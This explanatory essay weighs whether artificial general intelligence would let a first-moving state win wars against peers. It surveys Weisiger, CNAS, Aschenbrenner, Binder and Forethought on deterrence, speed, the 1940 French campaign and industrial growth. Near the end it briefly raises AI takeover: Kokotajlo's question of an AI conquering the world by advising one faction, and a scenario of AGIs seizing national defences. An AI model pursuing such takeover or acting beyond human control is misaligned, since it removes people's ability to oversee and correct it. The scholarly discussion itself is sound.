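# Would artificial general intelligence give an aggressor a decisive advantage in war?

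## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Scholars of international security disagree about whether a state that built AGI before its rivals could start a war and be confident of winning. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI would help a state in war but would not decide the outcome. Others expect that a state with a large enough lead in machine intelligence could overpower everyone else.

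Suppose two states have economies of similar size and modern armed forces, but only one has AGI so far. Its planners, weapons designers and hackers can use as many expert machine assistants as its data centres can run. If its leaders were thinking of attacking the other state, what would they have to be sure of before ordering it?

The attacker would have to know that its lead in artificial general intelligence was real, and that the rival had not secretly built or stolen the same technology. The lead would have to exist in weapons, plans and trained units as well as in a laboratory. It would have to last until the fighting ended, whatever the rival did in response. If the rival had nuclear weapons, the attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying them on the ground or stopping them in flight. The beaten state would also have to hand over whatever the attacker went to war for.

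A decisive advantage, then, is an edge that lets a state defeat a prepared peer quickly, with tolerable losses and with high, knowable probability. The probability must be knowable because a government that would win nine times in ten, but cannot tell its position from one in which it would win five times in ten, has no sound basis for attacking. AI makes this estimate harder than older weapons did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each conclude that they stood a good chance of winning. One of them might also enter the crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

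### AGI and superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI require human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, but they differ on which tasks and which humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) sort definitions by the milestone each uses: AI that matches humans at AI research, at the non-physical parts of science generally, at all cognitive work, or at all work, including physical work. They think AI might plausibly pass these milestones in that order.

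Which milestone a state has reached matters a good deal in war. AI that has mastered cognitive work could design a drone, write its software and plan its route. Without robots, it could not assemble the drone, carry shells to a gun or hold a trench, so the state would still depend on its factories and soldiers. AI that could also do physical work would remove much of that dependence. The definition of AGI used here covers only cognitive work.

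The leading systems of late 2026 come close to AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Ethan Mollick, 2026) judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI after it turned a small keyboard into a game console from a single prompt, though the model failed to notice that a literature course it had built was joyless. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from its own work. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the defence magazine Defense One, reported that experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

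Mollick calls this unevenness "jagged", as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks's group divided intelligence into ten domains, adapted human psychological tests to each, and found that the AI of 2025 was strong on knowledge but badly lacking in some basic faculties. A system's average performance may be what matters in an office, but an enemy will look for the tasks it does worst.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes a more concrete minimum of a great many AGIs, each much better than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. It says that dealing with such a system would be like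 negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

The answer may well differ between AGI at the level of capable humans and superintelligence. Human-level AGI would do the work that human staffs, engineers and analysts already do, but faster and in larger numbers. Military history is a reasonable guide to its effects, because many armies have had more or better staff officers than their opponents. Superintelligence might find weapons or methods that no human would have found, and nobody has fought a war against such an opponent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle who would win. An attacker can't be assured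 of success if nobody can say what a superintelligence would do in a war.

How long the gap between the two lasts matters as much as its size. Once AI can do AI research, each generation of systems can help build a better one, and progress may accelerate in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. If that took months, the first state to reach AGI might have superintelligence before its rivals had AGI, but if it took decades, they would have time to catch up. Fearon and other sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

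### Who has it, and who attacks

The first mover is the first state to build AGI and put it to military use. The definition includes military use because building AGI would not by itself make a state dominant, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of US-Chinese rivalry by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The state would also have to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and the study warns that attempts to turn AGI into dominance might sometimes fail.

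A peer is an opponent with a comparable economy and modern armed forces. We restrict the question to peers because a modern army can already rout an unprepared one without AGI, as the United States showed in Iraq. If an army with AGI did the same, we would learn little about a war between great powers.

The advantages of having AGI are separate from the advantages of attacking. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to getting it, only one has it, and both have it. When only one state has AGI, that state benefits regardless of who starts the war. It may well be the defender, since its rival has a motive to strike before the gap grows. This phase could be short, because the state without AGI could steal or reverse-engineer it. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to do this if China gets AGI first, and Beijing can presumably make the same plan. The phases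 may also blur together if AGI arrives so gradually that nobody can date it.

When both states have AGI, the question becomes whether AGI favours attack or defence. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear the opposite, for instance because AI might help an attacker invent new biological weapons. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz held in his early nineteenth-century treatise *On War* that attack and defence differ in kind and that defence is much stronger. He wrote before long-range weapons, so defence may no longer be stronger, but his distinction still applies. A technology can make both sides much more powerful and still leave the attacker worse off than before.

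### Three meanings of "decisive"

In this debate, "decisive" refers to several different results, and writers switch between them. The literature that Negele and colleagues survey includes the claim that AGI might give a decisive advantage "on the battlefield" and the very different claim that it might let a state overpower its rivals permanently.

In its narrowest sense, a "decisive" advantage is one that wins a battle. If a swarm of drones could react faster than any human crew, for example, it might destroy the defenders of a town or sink a group of ships.

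Winning a war against a peer takes more than a successful first blow. Clausewitz reasoned that a single blow could decide a war only if each side could bring all its means into action at once, which no side can do. The army in the field is only part of a country's strength. The rest lies in its fortresses, rivers, territory and population, and in allies who may join only after the fighting has begun. He thought these other resources were often larger than people supposed and often restored the balance after a great first defeat. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC but lost the war to armies that Rome raised afterwards. A peer, too, would have a lot left after losing the first battle. So anyone who thinks AGI would decide a war between peers has to explain either how the attacker would keep winning or how its first blow would reach everything the defender could use to recover.

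A war also has a political result. Clausewitz defined war as "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will", so the aim is the enemy's submission, and destroying his army is only the means. He also thought that the outcome of a whole war is not always final, because the conquered state may see it as a temporary misfortune that later politics can repair. Weisiger gives Afghanistan and Iraq as modern examples, where the United States had all the military capacity it needed but could not impose the form of government it wanted.

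Evidence for one of these results doesn't apply well to the others. If AI won every simulated dogfight against human pilots, that would be good evidence about air combat, weak evidence about a war between industrial powers, and almost no evidence about whether a defeated population would obey.

### Choosing against an opponent who is also choosing

Some problems have one right answer, which does not change in response to what the solver does. An engineer can calculate the lightest bridge that will carry a sixty-tonne tank, and a better mind or a faster computer will get closer to the answer. Much military work is of this type, including routing fuel, scheduling repairs and designing airframes, and AGI should do it better than people.

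In war, each side's best choice depends on what the other side chooses, and the other side is reasoning in the same way. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. No throw is always best, because rock beats scissors but loses to paper, and a player who favours one throw will lose to anyone who notices. The safe way to play is to choose at random, giving each throw a one-in-three chance. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities so that the opponent cannot predict the choice. Over many rounds, such a player wins about a third, loses about a third and draws the rest, whatever the opponent does. A child who chose throws by rolling a hidden die could therefore break even, on average, against a superintelligence.

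A good part of Weisiger's case rests on this idea, because he thinks enemies in war quickly learn to avoid being predictable. But the die protects the child only if the superintelligence can't see it and the rules allow no throws besides rock, paper and scissors. Armies are much easier to see than dice, because they have to move before they strike. And a player who invents a throw that beats all three doesn't need to predict anything. War allows new throws, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over how often a smarter side could find one and how long it would keep working.

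Besides the enemy's choices, Clausewitz described two other sources of uncertainty, ignorance and luck. Each commander fully knows only his own position and has to judge the other side's from unreliable reports. Clausewitz thought no other human activity involved chance so constantly, and he called war the one "most like a gambling game" (his German word, *Kartenspiel*, means a game of cards). He was arguing against some theorists of his day who were coming to see war as "a kind of algebraic action", which the two sides could in principle settle by comparing their forces without fighting. He thought the campaigns of 1813 to 1815 had proved them wrong.

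AGI would reduce some kinds of uncertainty more than others. Better sensors and better inference should reduce ignorance, perhaps a great deal. Nobody can foresee a choice that the enemy has not yet made and will make at random. A planner can guard against bad luck by keeping reserves and leaving margins, though these tie up resources. *‘Shadows of Uncertainty’* (2010), a study of Clausewitz's thinking on chance, stresses that in his account chance can create opportunities as well as wreck plans. That is more comfort to the victim than to the first mover, because the side that expects to lose may welcome an accident that upsets the other side's calculations.

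### What the belief does by itself

Governments will act on their beliefs about AGI well before anyone can test those beliefs in a war. A state that expects the first to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage has reasons to race, to hide its progress, and to consider striking a rival that is about to build it. Weisiger argues that if policymakers instead come to think the first mover's advantage is modest, they have much less reason for secrecy and haste, and war over the development of AGI becomes unlikely.

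Some of the behaviour is already visible. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A CNAS commentary (2025) describes proposals to prevent anyone from building such a capability, some of which go as far as military preemption. A CNAS report of August 2026 recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how to intervene to keep China from getting AGI. But the same report notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

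Negele and colleagues list milder forms of prevention, such as export controls and cyberattacks on data centres, and observe that states have rarely started preventive wars. The belief is dangerous even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

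## Weisiger's case that AGI would help without deciding wars

Weisiger, who studies war, leaves it to others to judge how soon anyone will build AGI. He asks what a state could do to its enemies with it. AGI could make better decisions than human commanders, and it would certainly make faster ones. He treats these advantages separately because an unpredictable enemy limits the value of better decisions, while nuclear weapons, countermeasures and the supply of machines limit the value of speed.

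### Better decisions

Weisiger argues that no single plan is sure to beat an enemy in war, because enemies soon learn to play mixed strategies. Even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose "a significant portion of the time", and its victories would still involve some losses. He doesn't estimate that portion, which would vary a great deal from one contest to another. He grants that generals sometimes fail to adapt, as in the First World War, but denies that any strategy or tactic is unbeatable.

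Weisiger adds that if the first military systems are as uneven in their abilities as the AI of 2025, an enemy with a strong motive to look for their blind spots will probably find some. An AGI that was much better than people on average could therefore offer fewer chances of a dramatic win, and more risk of a sudden failure, than its average performance would suggest. This worry should fade as systems improve, but the argument from mixed strategies would still hold because it applies even to a perfect intelligence.

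Weisiger argues that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". Troops who mass for an attack expose themselves to destructive firepower, while defenders can spread out, hide, combine different weapons and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

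Leaders have sometimes outwitted an enemy of similar strength over a whole campaign. Weisiger thinks they usually did it by taking risks that nobody could have known in advance to be wise. His main example is the German conquest of France.

### France, 1940

Britain and France went to war with Germany in September 1939 expecting it to last for years. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, thought the main German attack would come through central Belgium and planned to send his best armies there to meet it. Further south, the forts of the Maginot Line protected the border with Germany. The Ardennes, a region of wooded hills, lay between the two. French generals considered it almost impassable for tanks, and Gamelin left some of his weakest divisions to guard it.

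The original German plan did put the main effort in Belgium. On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft carrying some of the plan's documents crashed there, which strengthened Gamelin's belief in the Belgian route and led the Germans to reconsider it. Hitler then adopted General Erich von Manstein's idea. One group of armies would attack in the north as a decoy. Most of the armour would go through the Ardennes, cross the river Meuse around Sedan and drive to the English Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. In March, Gamelin unknowingly helped by extending his own planned advance into the Netherlands, using an army he had once kept in reserve.

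The attack began on 10 May. The leading armoured group had to squeeze 134,000 men and 1,222 tanks through the Ardennes, which caused huge traffic jams. Allied bombers could have turned the advance into chaos, but they were attacking targets further north. The Germans reached the Meuse in 57 hours, though the French high command had assumed they would need at least two weeks.

Three German armoured divisions tried to cross the river around Sedan on 13 May. French artillery destroyed 81 of one division's 96 rubber boats, and that division got across only after a team of eleven men, acting on their own initiative, knocked out seven bunkers. Another division arrived late and could not cross until its neighbour had silenced the French guns. That evening, a false report of German tanks caused the French division defending Sedan to flee, about twelve hours before the first German tank crossed the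 river. The next afternoon, the British sent 71 bombers to attack the crossings and lost at least 40 of them.

General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the corps at Sedan, then pushed on against orders and reached the Channel on 20 May, trapping the strongest Allied armies in the north. France signed an armistice on 22 June, after losing about 124,000 dead in six weeks.

Weisiger argues that if the French and British generals had understood the German plan sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they might have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have identified the best plan available to Germany, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

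Historians of the campaign mostly support him on this. Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), first published in 1995 as the official German history, concludes that the German victory was not inevitable. A HistoryNet review of the book calls the German plan foolhardy and says that "even a decent performance by the Allies should have stopped it cold". Nathan Jennings, a US Army officer, credits German boldness, missed French opportunities and "even sheer luck" in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* (2024). Germany had committed all its armoured units, so if the attack had failed, it would have had none left to resist a counter-offensive.

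It is harder to say how likely the German plan was to fail. The historian Ernest May thought a German defeat "more than conceivable" if the French had foreseen the attack through the Ardennes. A reviewer of his book *Strange Victory* in The New York Review of Books objects that a French victory would have required a long chain of "ifs". Even with better luck in the first battles, the French would still have had no strategic reserve, poor supplies and a slow chain of command. If the reviewer is right, the plan had better odds than most German generals believed. They still could not be sure it would succeed, and that uncertainty matters most for Weisiger's argument.

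The example fits his claim about unpredictable enemies much less well, because the French were very predictable despite having prepared for this war for twenty years. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, blames the defeat on Allied planning, which prepared for only one German course of action. Gamelin drew up three versions of his plan, and all three sent the Allied armies into Belgium. He had been warned, too. In a French exercise in 1938, an attack through the Ardennes broke the defence so completely that some questioned whether to publish the result.

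Better analysis also removed some of the risk. Aerial photographs seemed to show strong fortifications at Sedan, which made Guderian's superior, Gerd von Rundstedt, doubt the choice of crossing point. Specialists then studied the photographs and concluded that the fortifications were half-built, empty bunkers. An AGI might have learned far more about French reserves, communications and habits of command, but it could not have known whether a French general would change his mind on 11 May. The attack would still have been a gamble, though a government that would refuse to attack at even odds may well do so if the odds are nine to one in its favor.

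### Faster decisions

France in 1940 is also a case of the faster side winning, although Weisiger doesn't use it that way. According to the HistoryNet review, nearly all the German tanks were much inferior to the Allied ones, but Germany won the campaign through superior command. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. The German army had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators. When General Maxime Weygand took over the French command, his headquarters had one telephone, and the switchboard operator went to lunch from noon to two. May similarly attributed the defeat to the French general staff's inability to react quickly, according to a review of his *Strange Victory* in the magazine *America*.

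Speed helped Germany defeat France, a major power, in six weeks in 1940. That victory did not win Germany the war, because Britain fought on and the Soviet Union survived a similar attack in 1941. Still, anyone who doubts the value of speed has to explain what would stop a fast attacker today.

Weisiger considers some of the "wonder-weapons" that people imagine an AGI might provide: a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy, surveillance that reveals everything on the battlefield or the location of every nuclear weapon, and a machine that outthinks and outfights human soldiers. He accepts that any of these would change war dramatically and give its owner a significant advantage, but he expects several constraints to remain.

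The most obvious reason is nuclear weapons, since a state with a military AGI would still be vulnerable to an enemy's nuclear missiles. These weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single successful strike could do intolerable damage. As long as this is true, Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. Fearon has defended a similar view of nuclear deterrence. It follows that no state, with or without AGI, could directly threaten the core interests of a nuclear power.

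Many wars would still be possible, because most countries have no nuclear weapons and great powers also fight over matters that neither would risk a nuclear war for. Weisiger concedes that in such wars, an AGI acting at superhuman speed might overcome the things that make attacks difficult. Swarms of drones could overwhelm local defences, and constant surveillance could find troops who would otherwise stay hidden.

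Weisiger answers that the enemy would respond. In Ukraine, both sides have met the growing use of drones with defences ranging from targeted jamming to simple nets. Any machine that gives one side a large advantage becomes the obvious target for the other. In a war between peers, firepower is so intense that no system would survive for long. An army built around AGI would therefore need a constant stream of new machines, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

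This makes industrial capacity central to the argument. A state with a brilliant commander and ordinary factories could win its first battles and then run short of drones. Weisiger does not discuss whether AGI would also speed up factory production. If it did so quickly enough, resupply might become an advantage for the first mover.

He also argues that many of the benefits of speed would arrive well before AGI. Software doesn't need general intelligence to steer a drone or pick out a vehicle in an image. A modern army without AGI might already have machines that react faster than any human, in which case AGI would give its opponent a smaller advantage than it would against purely human forces.

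### From victory to political results

Even if the attacker overcomes all this and decisively defeats the enemy's conventional forces, it would still need people to do what it wants. Afghanistan and Iraq showed that military power does not guarantee that.

Weisiger accepts that AI propaganda can pollute public debate and make people sceptical even of genuine messages. But he does not believe that any wording, even an AGI's, would persuade politicians, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. Propaganda might even backfire, because people who suspected that every message favourable to the occupier came from its AGI might dismiss honest offers too, and nationalist resistance could harden.

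He extends the argument to a case he considers highly unlikely, in which one country gains a reliable nuclear monopoly. Nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons. A country with a monopoly might therefore not win everyday international disputes, and it would still face obstacles if it sought outright hegemony. His doubts about what victory can achieve thus don't depend on his being right about deterrence.

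### What he concedes, and what he concludes

Weisiger expects AGI to bring real military benefits, especially in the longer term. He thinks effective use of AI would widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones. It would also strengthen well-supplied defences by making it more dangerous to operate anywhere near them. A state that feared attack could therefore gain a lot from AGI, even if AGI did little for a state that wanted to conquer its neighbours.

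Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to far outperform people in cyber operations, because it might find and exploit software weaknesses much more effectively than human hackers can. But he doubts that even this could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have done serious damage, but none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use everything it has. He also argues that an AGI would have no reliable way around air gapping, the practice of keeping critical systems physically disconnected from outside networks. Air gaps matter more to his case than past attacks do, because those attacks were carried out by human hackers and are weak evidence of what a much better attacker could do.

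Weisiger concludes that the first country to use AGI in war would gain comparatively limited advantages. He adds that the military pursuit of AI will destabilise politics only if leaders come to believe that AI will have larger and more immediate effects than he expects. So even if he is right about how a war would go, leaders' mistaken beliefs could still make the world more dangerous.

### The conference behind the essay

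Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, published the essay alongside a report on its conference of 6 and 7 October 2025. Most of the experts at the conference seem to have held similar views. According to Henry and Shattuck, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, the participants debated deterrence hotly but agreed that nuclear weapons still dominate security among the great powers. They expected AI to be an important force multiplier but thought it unlikely to prevent a second strike or "suddenly allow total victory". A panel on AGI thought the technology would probably emerge gradually and reinforce existing power relations. In a companion essay, *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher likewise expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape, as similar innovations have.

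The participants worried more about how armies would use AI in the near term. Faster decisions could make it harder for governments to signal their intentions in a crisis, and officers overloaded with machine recommendations might approve them without real thought. Participants generally thought pre-emptive attacks on data centres developing AGI were unlikely, and saw cyberattacks and other covert interference as the more realistic danger. They noted that militaries change slowly, so the army that integrates AI best may do better than the one that gets the newest model first.

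This agreement shows that Weisiger's view was common among specialists in late 2025, but it adds little independent support. Henry and Shattuck cite Fearon for the claim about second strikes and total victory. His chapter appeared in an earlier volume from Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, edited by Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues. Henry and Shattuck do not say how many participants disagreed.

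### The premises

The table sets out what Weisiger's argument assumes. Some of the premises are about game theory, some about present technology and some about politics.

| Premise | Kind | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning cannot reliably beat an enemy who mixes its choices well | Game theory | A new option that beats everything the enemy can do |
| Real opponents quickly learn to be unpredictable | Game theory, applied to real armies | Armies that keep to one plan, as the French did in 1940 |
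| Early military AGI will have blind spots that an enemy can find | Present technology | Systems without serious weaknesses, or an enemy with no time to find them |
| Air gaps and similar protections keep critical systems out of reach | Present technology | A dependable way into disconnected systems |
| Firepower makes a prepared defence very costly to break | Present technology | Cheap machines that can attack without massing or hiding |
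| Countermeasures appear soon enough to limit each innovation | Present technology | Innovations that arrive faster than the enemy can respond |
| Armies lose machines quickly, so resupply limits what AGI can do | Present technology | Much faster production, or a war that ends before stocks run out |
| Many benefits of speed come before AGI | Present technology | Large gains that only general intelligence can provide |
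| Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop | Present technology | Reliable tracking or missile defence |
| Leaders will not risk even one nuclear strike | Politics | Leaders who are desperate, reckless or mistaken about the odds |
| Neither force nor propaganda reliably makes people give up their core interests | Politics | Much more effective persuasion or control, or a victor that needs no cooperation |
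| Leaders will recognise that the first mover's advantage is small | Politics | Governments that believe in a decisive advantage anyway |

Weisiger's argument is stronger because it can hold even if some of its premises fail, since an attacker would have to overcome several different obstacles. If countermeasures came too slowly, for instance, nuclear weapons could still deter an attack on a nuclear power. An attacker that could track every enemy missile might still struggle to govern the country it had beaten.

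But the premises could also fail together. Seven of the twelve describe present technology, and a system that could invent a new way to find submarines might also be able to design better drones and get into disconnected networks. Weisiger writes of an AGI that "significantly outperforms humans on average" but doesn't say by how much. The further a system exceeds human ability, the less safe it is to assume that the premises would fail only one at a time.

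## The case that AGI would be decisive

People who expect AGI to decide wars generally think that many of Weisiger's premises would fail together. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) describes this view as a belief in an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" and warns that an all-out race driven by that belief would endanger the United States.

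Four arguments support the belief that AGI would be decisive. AGI could invent weapons that the enemy cannot counter, make its owner's economy far larger than anyone else's, outwit stronger opponents, or improve so quickly that a short lead becomes an enormous one. A good reply to one argument may not work against another. For example, netting can stop a drone, but it doesn't help much against an enemy with ten times as many factories.

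### Decades of weapons research in a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. A state that used them for military research could make decades of progress in a few years.

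He asks readers to imagine the military history of the twentieth century compressed into less than ten years. An army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks after a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then stealth aircraft. A rival two years behind might have only tanks to use against nuclear missiles.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the effect of a technological gap. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition by his account, and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the manpower of a dug-in defender. But he estimates that the United States had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead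 and more than 3,000 tanks. The winning technology was guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He concludes that "no godlike advances are necessary", and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

Iraq was not a peer of the United States, but Aschenbrenner claims that two great powers that began the race as peers would not remain so. If one had the weapons of 2060 and the other had those of 2030, the second would be in Iraq's position, however large its economy had been at the start.

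The comparison is weaker on production. The coalition had already built its better weapons in quantity, and its crews had trained with them for years. A laboratory that designed the tank of 2060 in 2030 would still need to have it built in quantity and crews trained to use it. Weisiger also draws a different lesson from the Iraq War of 2003, that armies unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite opponent. If that is right, a well-prepared army with older equipment might do much better than Iraq did. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. His answer to the production problem is robot factories, so his argument about weapons depends partly on the argument about growth.

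Many AI researchers find the acceleration itself plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. They also quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of progress in a decade "seems likely" if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. These forecasts cover technology in general, and weapons may take longer because militaries still have to test them and train soldiers to use them.

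Jim Mitre of RAND makes a more cautious case. His testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd a month earlier. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asks what the American government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones. Such a model might find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems so well that it made possible a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not retaliate in cyberspace. Mitre calls this the problem of "wonder weapons", the first of his five problems.

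A country that had lost its ability to retaliate in cyberspace might still have its missiles. Mitre also describes a slower change, in which AGI shifts the balance between hiding and finding, or between precision and mass. He says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than being first to make the breakthrough. If that is true of AGI, the first mover could lose its advantage to a rival with a more adaptable army.

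Ben Zweibelson goes much further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press. He argues that existing strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI, that even nuclear weapons are an inadequate precedent, and that a state without AGI could neither defend itself against a hostile AGI nor deter it. Most military theorists assume that new technology changes the character of war but not its nature. Zweibelson doubts that this would hold once machines conceive of war in ways their designers can't understand. Weisiger ends his essay with the opposite view, that "the lessons (and limits) of past wars will still apply".

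Part of this disagreement is about definitions, because Zweibelson treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. His own opening scenario would also worry an aggressor. In May 2030, an American AGI takes control of the country's defences. Within twelve hours, a Chinese AGI judges the threat to be nearly certain and attacks. The two systems destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won. If existing frameworks do fail, an attacker has no good way to estimate its chances.

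### Outproducing the rest of the world

Weisiger argues that an army built around AGI would be limited by how fast it could replace its machines. Several researchers expect AGI to largely remove that limit through what they call an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast this could go. Building more factories today does little good without people to work in them. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so AGI would turn labour into something a factory can make. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

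Binder then uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could copy itself. He finds that physical output would double about every year, or in well under two years if he includes construction delays. If half the output went to consumption, it would double every 20 months. The calculation is conservative in assuming no new technology and no superintelligence, but it also assumes that AGI can do essentially all the physical work.

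He concludes that a head start would bring a military advantage, because with output doubling every year, the side two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. The automated economy would also need no workers to make its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

But the fourfold advantage would take time to appear. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and overall production to take several years. At that pace, a two-year head start would give the leader about 40% more electricity than its rival, which is useful but far from overwhelming.

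Other estimates of growth vary widely. In a RAND model of 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraced AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. The table shows what each rate would mean for two economies of equal size if one began growing at that rate two years after the other.

| Estimate | Growth | Leader's output compared with its rival's |
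|---|---|---|
| RAND, with AI agents | 3.8 percentage points faster | 1.08 times |
| Aschenbrenner, taking 30% as an example of "tens of percent" | 30% a year | 1.7 times |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | Doubling every 20 months | 2.3 times |
| Binder, all output reinvested | Doubling every year | 4 times |

A fourfold advantage could decide a war, but one of 8% would hardly affect it. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Binder objects that they usually reach this conclusion by denying that AI will be able to do what humans do. That is a fair criticism of some forecasts, but it does not show that his own is correct.

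The research organisation Forethought has asked whether one country could go further and outgrow everyone else put together. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) begins with the difference between ordinary growth and growth that keeps accelerating. If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio forever. But if a larger economy can build more robot workers and do more research, it may also grow at a faster rate. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

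Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. At each moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with double the output of another. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by about 80%, and a lead of two to one has become eleven to one. By the time the larger has grown about a hundredfold, it produces 99% of their combined output. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe growth only until physical limits slow it down.

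Forethought finds that the leading country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others if they traded with each other, because they would then grow as one bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. The share itself can't rise eightfold from a quarter, but American output could rise eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third of it to eight thirds. No country can make everything it needs, including advanced chips, so a sudden end to trade might briefly cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader that expected its economy to double within months might accept that loss.

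Copying is a more serious problem. A country behind the frontier can imitate what the leader had to discover. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad. For example, German workers following instructions from American AI might build the first advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next ones there. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

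Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop this. That is reasonable in a study of economics, but a rival would probably notice that it was falling behind and might have years to respond.

The country that built AGI first might not grow fastest. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. In that case, the growth argument could support the claim that a country other than the first to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

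### Small forces that toppled empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, looked for cases in which a side with few men and only somewhat better technology conquered a much larger opponent. He described three in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts in 2020. He was asking whether an AI could take over the world, but he imagined it doing so partly by advising one group of humans against another. A state with AGI would be in a similar position to the group being advised.

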